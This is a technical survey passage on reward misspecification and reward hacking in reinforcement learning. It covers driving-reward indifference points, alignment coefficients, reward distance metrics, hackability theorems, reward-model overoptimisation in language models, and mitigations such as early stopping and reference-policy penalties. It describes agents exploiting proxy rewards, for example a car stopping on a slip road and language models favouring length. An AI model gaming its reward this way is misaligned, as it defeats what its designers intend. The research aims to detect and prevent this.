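If a designer suspects a loophole, the most useful comparison is between the returns of an episode that contains the bad behaviour and a copy changed just enough to remove it. If the episode with the bad behaviour has the higher return, the reward probably encourages that behaviour. Designers with a simulator can make the same comparison by running hand-coded policies, some that exploit the loophole and some that do the task as intended.

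### Indifference points

A reward can correctly rank a good trip above staying parked, and staying parked above a crash, yet still favour taking far too much risk. An indifference point is the probability at which a gamble has the same value under the reward as a certain outcome.

Suppose a 10 km trip earns 10 points, a crash costs 100 and ends the trip before any progress, and staying parked earns 0. If the probability of a crash is q, the expected return from driving is

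10(1 − q) − 100q = 10 − 110q.

Driving earns more expected reward than parking whenever the crash risk per trip, q, is below 1/11, or about 9 percent. At q = 1/11, where the two earn the same, the car completes on average ten trips, or 100 km, for every crash.

The designer can also work backwards from an acceptable risk. If people would refuse to use a car that crashed once for every thousand successful trips, the penalty must be more than 10,000, because a thousand trips earn 10,000 points. Each further such question narrows the range of suitable penalties. Shi and Knox extend the idea to several weights at once, tracking all the weights that fit the answers so far. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues next ask about the pair of imagined outcomes on which the remaining candidates disagree most. They also let the two outcomes differ in at most two respects, hoping to make the question easier to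 answer.

Two of the nine driving rewards ranked parking above a certain crash, so Knox and colleagues calculated their indifference points. The first, by Isele and colleagues, was for crossing an intersection. Success is worth about 0.8, staying parked −1 and crashing halfway −10.1. Driving and parking are equally good if the probability of success p satisfies

0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1,

which gives p = 0.835. The reward therefore favours driving even if the car crashes on nearly one crossing in six. The crossing is only about 20 metres long, so this amounts to a collision every 0.11 km.

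The time limit also affects this result. A parked car loses 0.01 points at each step, which adds up to 1 point over 20 seconds. At intersections with an obstructed view, the limit was 60 seconds, so a parked car would lose 3 points. If the other returns stayed the same, the car could then crash on about 35 percent of crossings before parking became the better choice. Lengthening the limit to give the agent more time to learn would therefore also raise the crash rate at which crossing still scores better than parking.

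The second reward, by Cai and colleagues, was the most cautious of the nine, with an indifference point of 1.02 km per collision. Knox and colleagues estimate that a car that crashed that often would have 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. Their human figures count only collisions reported to the police, but the minor bumps this leaves out are unlikely to account for a factor of 2,000.

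A possible defence of an unrealistically small collision penalty is that an agent crashes often at first, so with a realistic penalty it may learn that it is safest never to move. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but suggest starting from a better policy or using a rigorous form of shaping. For example, the designer could begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the agent improves. The agent would still get practice, and the final reward would reflect how bad a crash is.

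### Eight checks

The imagined trips and the indifference points are two of the eight checks that Knox and colleagues recommend.

| Problem | How to recognise it | Result of the review |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward encourages a way of driving, with no guarantee that this is harmless | 13 of 19 papers clearly used shaping |
| Wrong ranking | A trip that people consider worse has a higher return | 7 of 9 rewards |
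| Wrong risk tolerance | The indifference point allows more risk than people would | All 9 rewards |
| Loopholes | Trained agents keep doing something bad that the reward encourages | No blatantly catastrophic cases |
| Missing outcomes | The reward ignores something people care about, such as passenger comfort | No count |
| Double counting | Two terms measure the same outcome, such as collisions and repair costs | No count |
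| Trial and error | The designers adjusted the reward until agents performed better | All 8 papers whose authors described the process |
| Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the reward, the discount factor, the length of a step or how episodes end | 9 of 10 papers |

A reward that fails any of the first four checks is flawed, but failing one of the others is only a warning. Knox and colleagues suspect that catastrophic loopholes are absent because the designers found them by trial and error and adjusted the reward to remove them. That would still leave flaws that the tested agents had not learned to exploit, such as a preference for crashing over staying parked.

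The papers often did not give speeds and distances, so the estimates depend on assumptions about them. Knox and colleagues published the arithmetic so that readers could try other assumptions, and they expect the overall result to hold. The review covers only driving, though, and includes too few papers to show how common the same mistakes are elsewhere.

### Measuring agreement with a person's ranking

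Checking imagined behaviours produces a list of mistakes. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn such a list into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks some trajectories, or gambles over trajectories, and the reward function ranks them by expected return. If the two rankings agree on P pairs and disagree on Q, and there are no ties, the coefficient is

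(P − Q) / (P + Q).

A score of 1 means the rankings agree completely, and −1 means they are exactly opposite. If X pairs are tied only under the reward and Y only in the person's ranking, the denominator becomes √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

The driving reward in Knox's lecture, for example, ranks a trip with a 10 percent chance of a crash above staying parked, while most people would rank them the other way around. Adding a trip sure to succeed and one sure to crash makes four options, which form six pairs. The reward puts five pairs in the right order and one in the wrong order, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67.

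A reward that ranked staying parked above a successful trip, but ordered the other five pairs correctly, would also score 0.67. A car trained on it would never leave the garage, while one trained on the first reward could crash on every tenth trip. The coefficient treats all misordered pairs as equally serious, so designers should look at which pairs are misordered as well as the score.

Multiplying the reward by a positive number leaves the coefficient unchanged. Potential-based shaping also leaves it unchanged if the trajectories in each pair start from the same state or the same distribution of states. Otherwise, a high potential at one starting state could reverse a comparison.

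Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 people who had experience of reinforcement learning. The participants saw an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories, then repeatedly chose between two rewards for an agent on a small grid with food and water. When they saw only the rewards, they chose the one that trained better agents 65 percent of the time. This rose to 93 percent when they also saw the coefficients, and to 95 percent with the addition of a plot of the two rankings. The paper's headline improvement of 41 percent is relative to the original success rate. Adding the coefficient reduced average reported workload from 3.19 to 1.96 on a seven-point scale.

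The test rather favoured the coefficient. The "expert" ranking came from the task's own performance measure, so it was consistent and correct, and the test did not count the time needed to produce a ranking. Three participants also made no mistakes without help.

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), eleven practitioners adjusted the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft, using a human expert's choices between pairs of video clips. Everyone could see the return of each clip, and six of them could also see the trajectory alignment coefficient. Agents trained on those six people's final rewards reached the landing pad in 63 percent of attempts, compared with 20 percent for the other five.

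The difference was statistically significant, but the groups were tiny. The second group's average and standard error are what we would expect if one person's reward had worked nearly every time and the other four people's had hardly worked at all. The coefficient also didn't save much labour. People who had it made an average of 44 adjustments, compared with 50 for those who didn't.

Muslimani, Du and colleagues also developed a smooth version of the coefficient that software can maximise directly. Maximising it may produce better rewards, but designers would need to leave some comparisons out of the fitting so they can test the result independently.

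The choice of trajectories matters as much as the formula. On the grid, scores from 12 varied trajectories closely matched scores from 1,200, but a driving game appears to need more data. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) found that the coefficient reliably predicted which rewards would succeed only when there were enough comparisons. Its main experiments had collected at most 40, fewer than the 66 in a full ranking of 12 trajectories and probably too few for the score to help much.

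The trajectories also need to include the cheating the designer is worried about. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, who also used the coefficient, collected their trajectories while training an agent on the reference reward. An agent trained on a faulty reward might do things that none of those trajectories include. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues instead collected trajectories from agents partly trained on several different rewards. These trajectories seem more likely to include such behaviour.

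### Distances between rewards

If designers already have a reward they trust, they can compare another reward with it directly. This is mainly useful for testing methods that learn rewards, since researchers can try these methods on tasks where they know the correct reward.

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) proposes a distance between reward functions called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It avoids the problems with simply subtracting one reward function from the other. Doubling every reward can produce a large difference without changing the ranking of policies, while a reward function whose values are all close to zero is almost equal to its negative, even though the two rank policies in opposite orders.

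EPIC first removes potential-based shaping. Let R(s, a, s′) be the reward for moving from state s to state s′ by action a. EPIC replaces it with

R(s, a, s′) + the average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where S and S′ are random states and A is a random action. If a designer raises the potential of state s, the first term falls, but so does R(s, A, S′), which the formula subtracts, so the two changes cancel. The same happens with the potential of s′.

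The next step is to calculate the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a set of transitions (moves from one state to another). The distance between the rewards is √((1 − ρ) / 2). It is 0 for rewards that differ only in shaping and scale, about 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards and 1 for opposite rewards.

Comparing two rewards before training can reveal differences that training would miss. Gleave and colleagues describe two rewards for a three-by-three grid that lead to the same route if the agent always moves where it intends. If it sometimes slips, one of the rewards favours a detour that loses 1 point, because the direct route risks losing 4. Someone who trained an agent on each reward in a grid without slipping could conclude that the rewards were equivalent, but the EPIC distance between them, which is calculated without training, is 0.27.

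A small EPIC distance also limits how much true return an agent can lose by following the best policy for the wrong reward. But the limit can be very loose, and it holds only if the collection of transitions includes every move the best policies would make. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage to show what happens when some of those moves are missing. In their example, an agent has to get round a wall to reach a goal. Mirage is identical to the true reward except near one state on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal.

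They measured the distance from the true reward to Mirage and to several learned rewards, using transitions from an agent that moved at random, an expert, and a mixture of the two. The last column gives the average true return of agents trained on each reward, which was −5.2 for the true reward.

| Reward | Distance, random agent | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
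| Learned from reward values | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Learned from demonstrations | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

For the three learned rewards, a small distance went with a good return whichever collection of transitions was used. But with transitions from the random agent or the expert alone, Mirage looked like the best reward in the table, although it produced the worst agents. The random agent rarely got far enough to find the false goal, and the expert had no reason to go near it. The mixture exposed Mirage's flaw because the expert sometimes got the agent past the wall and the random moves then took it off course.

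*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) raises a different objection to EPIC, which pairs random states, including pairs that no single move could connect, such as opposite ends of a maze. A learned reward may give meaningless values for such jumps because its training data contained none. The paper proposes a distance, DARD, that accounts for how the environment works.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, also use the environment. Their method, whose name is short for Standardised Reward Comparison, starts by replacing each reward with a version that is the same for all rewards that differ only in ways irrelevant to the ranking of policies. One way to do this is to choose any policy, perhaps a random one, and let V(s) be its expected return from state s. The adjusted reward for an action is

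the average of [R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′) − V(s)],

where S′ is now the state that the action actually leads to. This is how much better or worse the action is than the policy's usual behaviour in that state, so shaping has no effect on it. The method then rescales both adjusted rewards to a standard size and measures the distance between them.

A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues also proved that, unlike EPIC, it sets upper and lower limits on the worst possible loss from using one reward in place of the other, measured as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst possible returns. EPIC sets neither limit. In a test on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.856 for a STARC distance, 0.782 for DARD and 0.778 for EPIC.

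In larger environments, researchers have to estimate these distances from samples, which makes them harder to interpret. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues added random potential-based shaping to the true reward. The distance between the shaped and true rewards should have been 0, but the estimate was about 0.90. The estimate for the exact opposite of the true reward was 1.71, so the rewards were still ranked in a sensible order. Such estimates can help researchers choose between candidate rewards, but are less useful for deciding whether the best candidate is good enough.

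### Hackable pairs

A designer cannot check every possible behaviour. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* examines when a proxy reward could pass every possible check. It defines two reward functions as hackable, relative to a set of policies, if they rank some pair of policies in the set in strictly opposite orders. If no such pair exists, switching to a policy in the set with a higher proxy return never lowers the true return.

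Suppose a robot has time to clean one room a day. The true reward is 2 for cleaning the kitchen, 1 for cleaning the bedroom and 0 for staying in the dock, but the proxy reward is 1 for cleaning the kitchen and 0 for anything else.

| Policy | True return per day | Proxy return per day |
|---|---|---|
| Always the kitchen | 2 | 1 |
| Always the bedroom | 1 | 0 |
| Always the dock | 0 | 0 |
| Kitchen on 40 percent of days, otherwise the dock | 0.8 | 0.4 |

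Among the first three policies, the proxy fails to distinguish the bedroom from the dock but never reverses the true order. The fourth policy, which chooses at random, has a higher proxy return than always cleaning the bedroom but a lower true return, so the pair of rewards is hackable once the robot is allowed to randomise.

This is an instance of a general theorem. A reward is trivial if it gives every policy the same return, and two rewards are equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order. Over all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they are equivalent or at least one is trivial.

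The proof relies on returns being weighted sums. If the robot cleans the kitchen with probability k and the bedroom with probability b, its true return is 2k + b and its proxy return is k. We can plot each policy as the point (k, b). Policies with the same true return lie on a straight line, as do policies with the same proxy return, but the two lines have different slopes. We can therefore adjust a policy that does each of the three things fairly often so that one return rises and the other falls. For example, raising k by 0.1 and lowering b by 0.3 raises the proxy return by 0.1 and lowers the true return by 0.1.

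No direction raises one return and lowers the other if both returns increase in exactly the same direction, which makes the rewards equivalent, or if one return never changes, which makes its reward trivial. In a larger environment, each coordinate is the discounted number of times that a policy takes a particular action in a particular state. The return is still a weighted sum of the coordinates, so the argument works for any set of policies with room to move in every direction. Considering only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't help, because those sets still have that room.

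The theorem's conclusion can fail for a finite set of policies because there are gaps between them. If we start with the true reward and gradually lower the bedroom's value from 1, the three policies that each always do one thing stay in the same order until the value reaches 0, where the bedroom ties with the dock. The bedroom and dock policies swap places only below 0. At the tie, the new reward reverses no pair of policies, yet it is neither equivalent to the true reward nor trivial. A finite environment has only finitely many deterministic policies, so the conclusion can fail for them too.

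*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* states that such a proxy exists for any finite set containing at least two policies that behave differently. This is slightly too broad, because if there are only two policies and the true reward ranks one higher, a non-trivial proxy must either rank them the same way, which makes it equivalent to the true reward, or reverse them, which makes the pair of rewards hackable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the condition by requiring that the policies not all lie on a single line when plotted in this way.

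A more common mistake is to leave equivalence out of the theorem about all stochastic policies. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* does this in its abstract, which says that two rewards can be unhackable only if one of them is constant. The theorem itself also allows the two rewards to be equivalent. For example, doubling a reward or adding potential-based shaping gives a reward that is unhackable with respect to the original, even if neither is constant.

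Under the correct theorem, a proxy that omits something important, or even gets one weight slightly wrong, will still usually be hackable. A perfect alignment coefficient on 12 trajectories doesn't contradict this, because it shows only that the reward ranks those 12 correctly.

But the theorem doesn't show that training will find a bad policy. In the cleaning example, cleaning the kitchen every day gives both the highest proxy return and the highest true return. So although the pair is hackable, an agent trained until it could improve no further would do what its owner wanted.

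The definition also treats every reversal alike, however small the loss and however unlikely training is to reach the policies involved. A dishwashing robot's reward would be hackable if some policy solved climate change and left the dishes dirty, but nobody expects a robot to find that policy while learning to wash dishes. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* suggests that later work could ignore small losses or consider how likely training is to reach each policy. Another option is to guarantee unhackability over fewer policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its repaired proxy is unhackable over just two policies, the best one for that proxy and a reference policy.

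Simple good behaviours with a modest proxy return are more worrying. An agent may learn them early, giving people confidence in the reward, and later switch to a bad behaviour with a higher proxy return. For example, the vacuum might drive carefully until it discovered reversing.

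## Deciding how hard to optimise an imperfect reward

A reward that ranks some behaviours wrongly can still be useful if the designers stop training before the agent learns those behaviours. So designers have to decide how hard to optimise a reward they don't fully trust.

The problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of exams. Students who know a subject tend to pass exams in it, but students with a strong enough incentive to pass may cheat, which raises their marks without adding to their knowledge.

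### Noise and unfamiliar territory

Random error accounts for part of the gap. Suppose the designers test many policies with a noisy sensor and keep the one with the highest score. If true returns and sensor errors are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, a policy that scores 20 points above average is on average only 10 points better. In general,

expected true lead = measured lead × (variance of true returns) / (variance of true returns + variance of errors).

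This is disappointing but fairly harmless, because a higher score still means a higher expected true return. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, point out that this kind of noise can't explain why the true return sometimes falls as the score rises.

A fall can happen when optimisation takes the agent into situations where the old relationship no longer holds, as with the reward model that overrated the reversing vacuum. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the same process in current language models. If the longer answers in a collection are usually the better ones, a reward model may learn to reward length. Training then produces answers longer than any in the collection, and at some point extra length stops improving them.

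### Leaving something out

The relationship can also break down because the agent runs out of easy ways to raise its score. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose proxy includes only some of them. The person's utility rises with every attribute, but a resource limit prevents all of them from rising together, and each attribute has a minimum. The robot changes the world gradually until its proxy is as high as it can go.

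One of their examples is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose these two start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and none of the four can go below 0.

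| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best for the designers | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Further optimisation | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Highest proxy | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the robot gives up a little diversity for a lot of revenue, and the designers are better off. Later it gives up more diversity for each unit of revenue, and the last 0.14-point gain in the proxy reduces utility by almost 2 points.

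Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the process settles, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the resources to raise something in the proxy. They also showed that utility ends up below any given level, however low, if some omitted attribute can fall far enough and the possible states at or above each level of utility form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, the second condition means that moving far enough in any direction is either impossible or bad.

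The website example can't show unlimited loss because a sum of squares works as a resource limit only while attributes stay at or above zero. Below zero, lowering an attribute would use up resources instead of freeing them. Many real losses are limited too, such as the damage a vacuum can do to a chair.

Two remedies follow from the model. One is to make the robot leave the omitted attributes as they are, so that any gain in the proxy is a gain in utility. But the designers would need a way to protect things they had failed to mention. On the website, all the resources are also already in use, so holding diversity and well-being at 7 would rule out any improvement.

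The other remedy is to keep revising the proxy so that it rewards whatever matters most at the margin. In the website example, the designers should reward revenue and engagement until all four attributes reach 5, then stop. This works if the robot doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly compared with how fast people can react. If the robot might be wasteful, the only choice that guarantees no loss is to turn it off immediately.

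### Larger networks and longer training

In 2022 there was little systematic evidence about when trained agents start to exploit a reward. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine proxy rewards for four simulated environments and trained neural networks of different sizes on these rewards. The largest network had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the environment.

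| Environment | Proxies | True reward fell | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Pandemic restrictions | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| The video game *Riverraid* | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Insulin doses | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In one traffic task, the agent controls a car that has to join a motorway from a slip road. The designers want short journeys, but the proxy reward is the average speed of all the cars. Agents with small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with networks above a certain size stopped the car on the slip road instead. This raised the average speed because the many cars already on the motorway no longer had to slow down, but the stopped car made no progress on its journey.

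Someone who had tested only the smaller networks would have had little warning. Pan and colleagues conclude that extrapolating a trend is not enough to catch this sort of failure. Checking that the proxy correlates well with the true reward isn't enough either, because in most of their tasks the two were clearly positively correlated over whole episodes, even where optimising the proxy lowered the true reward.

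Longer training had a similar effect in *Riverraid*, where the player flies a plane along a river. The agent was meant to stay alive and move smoothly, but the proxy gave too little weight to smoothness. The proxy and true rewards both rose at first, and then the true reward fell. Larger networks had not lowered the true reward with this proxy. Giving the traffic agent finer control over its acceleration also lowered the true reward, although the proxy reward stayed about the same.

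Greater ability didn't always lower the true reward. In another *Riverraid* task, the proxy rewarded surviving without shooting, and the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points for passing checkpoints, so both rewards rose.

Some of these results also depend on which reward we call true. In the insulin task, Pan and colleagues used the patient's health risk as the proxy and the cost of treatment as the true reward. Larger networks reduced the risk but used so much insulin that treatment became more expensive. Many patients would call that an improvement. Later researchers used the same simulator with health as the true reward and a proxy that prioritised saving money.

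### Over-optimising a reward model

Gao and colleagues measured how the gap grows when language models train on learned rewards. Because human judgments would have been too expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores, the gold reward, as the truth. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with this model. They then trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these pairs and optimised answers against the proxies.

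They used reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and software keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They compared amounts of optimisation using the KL divergence from the original policy. This is the logarithm of how many times more likely the new policy is than the original to give an answer, averaged over the new policy's answers. For best-of-n sampling it is about log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 for a thousand answers and 10 for sixty thousand.

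If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward followed these curves:

best-of-n sampling: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

α and β depend on the proxy. Roughly, α determines how quickly the gold reward rises at first, and β determines how soon it starts to fall. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n sampling reaches its highest gold reward, 1.25, at d = 2.5, which means choosing from about 1,400 answers. By d = 5, the gain has fallen to zero. Halving β would double both the highest gold reward and the value of d at which it occurs. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

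Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so they could withstand more optimisation. More comparisons also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 the proxies hardly did better than chance. Policy size mattered much less. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with better answers than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

This seems to contradict Pan and colleagues, who found that larger networks often did worse. The reason may be that their networks learned each task from scratch, so only the larger ones could find certain exploits, while both of Gao and colleagues' policies could already write many kinds of fluent answers. Gao and colleagues also compared only two sizes of policy, which is too few to establish a trend.

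The gold reward was itself a model, so these curves don't show any difference between what judges approve of and what people want. For example, the robot hand that only appeared to hold an object would have counted as a success.

Some methods train a language model directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's preferences used as the ground truth. Correcting for answer length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

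Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimisation a given number of comparisons can support. In their theoretical model, the largest possible gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log M and K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on the KL divergence. The limit should therefore grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. A lower limit wastes information, and a higher one risks optimising the proxy's errors.

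It takes much more data to make a little more room for optimisation. If the gain were proportional to √(log M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40 percent. Aouad and colleagues tested this range with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. Their formula fitted well, but a plain logarithm fitted about equally well for the smallest proxy, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root. They selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy.

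It is less clear that KL divergence is the right thing to limit. Gao and colleagues found that subtracting a penalty for KL divergence from the reward during training had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping sooner, though they warn that the result may depend on their settings. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes training in stages and measuring the penalty at each stage from the latest policy instead of the original one. In theory this leads to the same final policy as a single stage with a weaker penalty. The proxy rewards were about the same, but the true reward was significantly higher with stages, so the path a policy takes during training seems to matter as well as its distance from the original policy.

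### Stopping early

Designers who can measure the true return during training can easily decide when to stop. They can save copies of the policy as it trains and go back to an earlier one if the true return falls. They need to measure it often because the fall may be sudden.

Karwowski and colleagues give a rule for designers who can't measure the true return. The rule treats each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy does each thing, as in the earlier explanation of hackability. Suppose a robot can clean one room a day. Cleaning the kitchen is worth 1 and cleaning the bedroom is worth 2, but the proxy counts only the kitchen.

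| Stage of training | Kitchen | Bedroom | Dock | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 20% | 60% | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| No idle days left | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Highest proxy return | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

At first the robot can clean the kitchen on days when it would have stayed in its dock, so both returns rise. Once there are no idle days, it can clean the kitchen more often only by cleaning the bedroom less often. In the picture, the policy moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest until it reaches the boundary of what is possible, then moves along it.

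Let φ be the angle between the direction in which the policy is moving and the direction that would raise the proxy fastest if there were no boundary. Let θ be the largest angle the designers think possible between that second direction and the corresponding direction for the true reward. In the worst case the two angles add up, and the true return falls once φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees. The designers should stop at that point, which is when the proxy's gain per unit of distance drops below sin θ times its greatest possible value.

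If we plot how often the robot cleans the kitchen against how often it cleans the bedroom, φ is 0 degrees at first and 45 degrees along the boundary. The angle between the true reward and the proxy is about 63 degrees. The two angles along the boundary add up to 108 degrees, which is more than 90, so the robot should stop when it reaches the boundary, with a true return of 1.2. Karwowski and colleagues use a separate coordinate for every action in every state, which changes the angles but not the argument. In larger problems the policy may meet several boundaries, and φ grows at each one, so the danger increases as training continues.

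To use the rule, the designers need an upper limit on θ. An overestimate makes them stop optimising too soon, whereas an underestimate can remove the rule's protection entirely. They might get a limit from experts' scores of some behaviour, or from the amount of data used to train a learned reward. They also need to know how often the policy takes each action in each state, which takes substantial resources to estimate in a large environment.

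In experiments with small grids, trees and random environments, the true return rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of cases, counting any fall, however small. The rule prevented all of these falls. The researchers had constructed both rewards, so they could calculate the angle, which real designers can't do.

### Staying near a reference policy

Another approach is to let training continue but keep the agent close to a policy people already trust. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) start from the idea that designers choose a proxy because it works for the behaviour they have in mind. Average speed, for example, is a reasonable measure of traffic flow when people drive normally. They therefore define a proxy by its correlation with the true reward over the states and actions of a reference policy, such as a model of human driving, and define reward hacking as optimising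 the proxy and getting a lower true return than the reference policy.

They proved a lower limit on how much the true return improves. Let r be the correlation, and measure both gains over the reference policy in standard deviations of the reward under that policy. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)),

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence, a measure of how far the agent's visits to states and actions have moved from the reference policy's. If r = 0.8, χ² = 1 and the proxy gain is 1, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. The result applies only if the agent never does anything that the reference policy never does.

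The chi-squared divergence penalises behaviour that is rare under the reference policy much more heavily than the KL divergence does. Suppose the reference policy spends 0.1 percent of its time in some situation and the agent spends 10 percent. The KL divergence is about 0.37 and the chi-squared divergence about 9.8. If the agent spends 20 percent of its time there, the divergences rise to about 0.88 and 40.

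The usual penalty in training language models compares the trained policy's action probabilities with those of a reference policy in each situation the agent reaches. Laidlaw and colleagues instead compare how often the two policies reach each situation, because small changes in action can add up. Suppose a vacuum can fall into a sunken living room and can't climb out. A reference policy with a 0.1 percent risk of falling at each step has about a 10 percent chance of being stuck after 100 steps. With a 1 percent risk, the chance is 63 percent. The difference in actions at any one step is too small to affect the usual penalty much, but the difference in where the two vacuums spend their time is large. In the insulin simulator, giving slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step led to glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

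For a language model that gives a single answer, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent. They differ for agents that take many steps.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in five environments. Higher numbers are better, and each is the median of five training runs.

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on visits | Trained on true reward |
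|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Every agent trained without a penalty did worse than the reference policy. Penalising visits worked better than penalising actions in all four environments where the two penalties differ, and for insulin only penalising visits improved on the reference policy.

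These results are for the best penalty weight, which the researchers could identify because they knew the true reward. The theorem suggests a weight, but calculating it requires the correlation r. The method also needs a second neural network, trained to tell the agent's visits from the reference policy's, to estimate how the two differ. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which optimises for a worst case instead, relies on the same kind of estimate.

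### Treating the written reward as evidence

Designers usually write a reward with particular situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) proposes that an agent treat the reward as evidence about what the designers want in those situations, rather than as a definition of what they want everywhere.

In its example, a designer called Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She writes and tests the reward in a world of grass and dirt, but the robot later works in a world that also has lava. An agent that took the reward literally might drive straight across the lava, because Alice never included a penalty for lava.

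The method considers many possible true rewards and asks how likely Alice would have been to write her reward if each were correct. By Bayes' rule,

probability of a true reward, given the written one ∝ probability of writing that reward, given the true one × prior probability of the true reward.

It assumes that Alice probably wrote something that works well in her test world. If she had liked robots on the grass, she would probably have written a different reward, so the robot can be fairly sure she doesn't want it there. But her test world had no lava, so the robot can't learn from her reward whether lava is good or bad.

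The robot may still cross the lava even if it is uncertain about the lava's value. Suppose a lava square is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or 10 points, and a short cut across two of them saves 4 points. The average value of lava is 0, so a robot that maximised its expected reward would take the short cut. A robot that planned for the worst case would go round, because it would lose 20 points on the lava to save 4. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes several ways to plan cautiously, including comparing each state's reward with that of a familiar baseline.

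In the experiments, the robot learned to avoid lava even when Alice had not given it a feature for recognising lava and it had to work from raw observations. But the method can't correct a reward that was wrong in the situations the designers had in mind. The vacuum's designers were thinking of a flat full of furniture when they penalised only collisions with the front bumper. An agent that assumed their reward worked well in such a flat might infer that they didn't mind collisions at the back.

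### Discounting uncertain rewards

A more recent proposal lowers the value of any action whose reward is in doubt. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, gives each action the score

estimated value / (1 + λ(ασ₁ + βσ₂)),

where σ₁ is the disagreement among several estimates of the action's value, σ₂ is the disagreement among people who judge the reward, and λ, α and β are weights.

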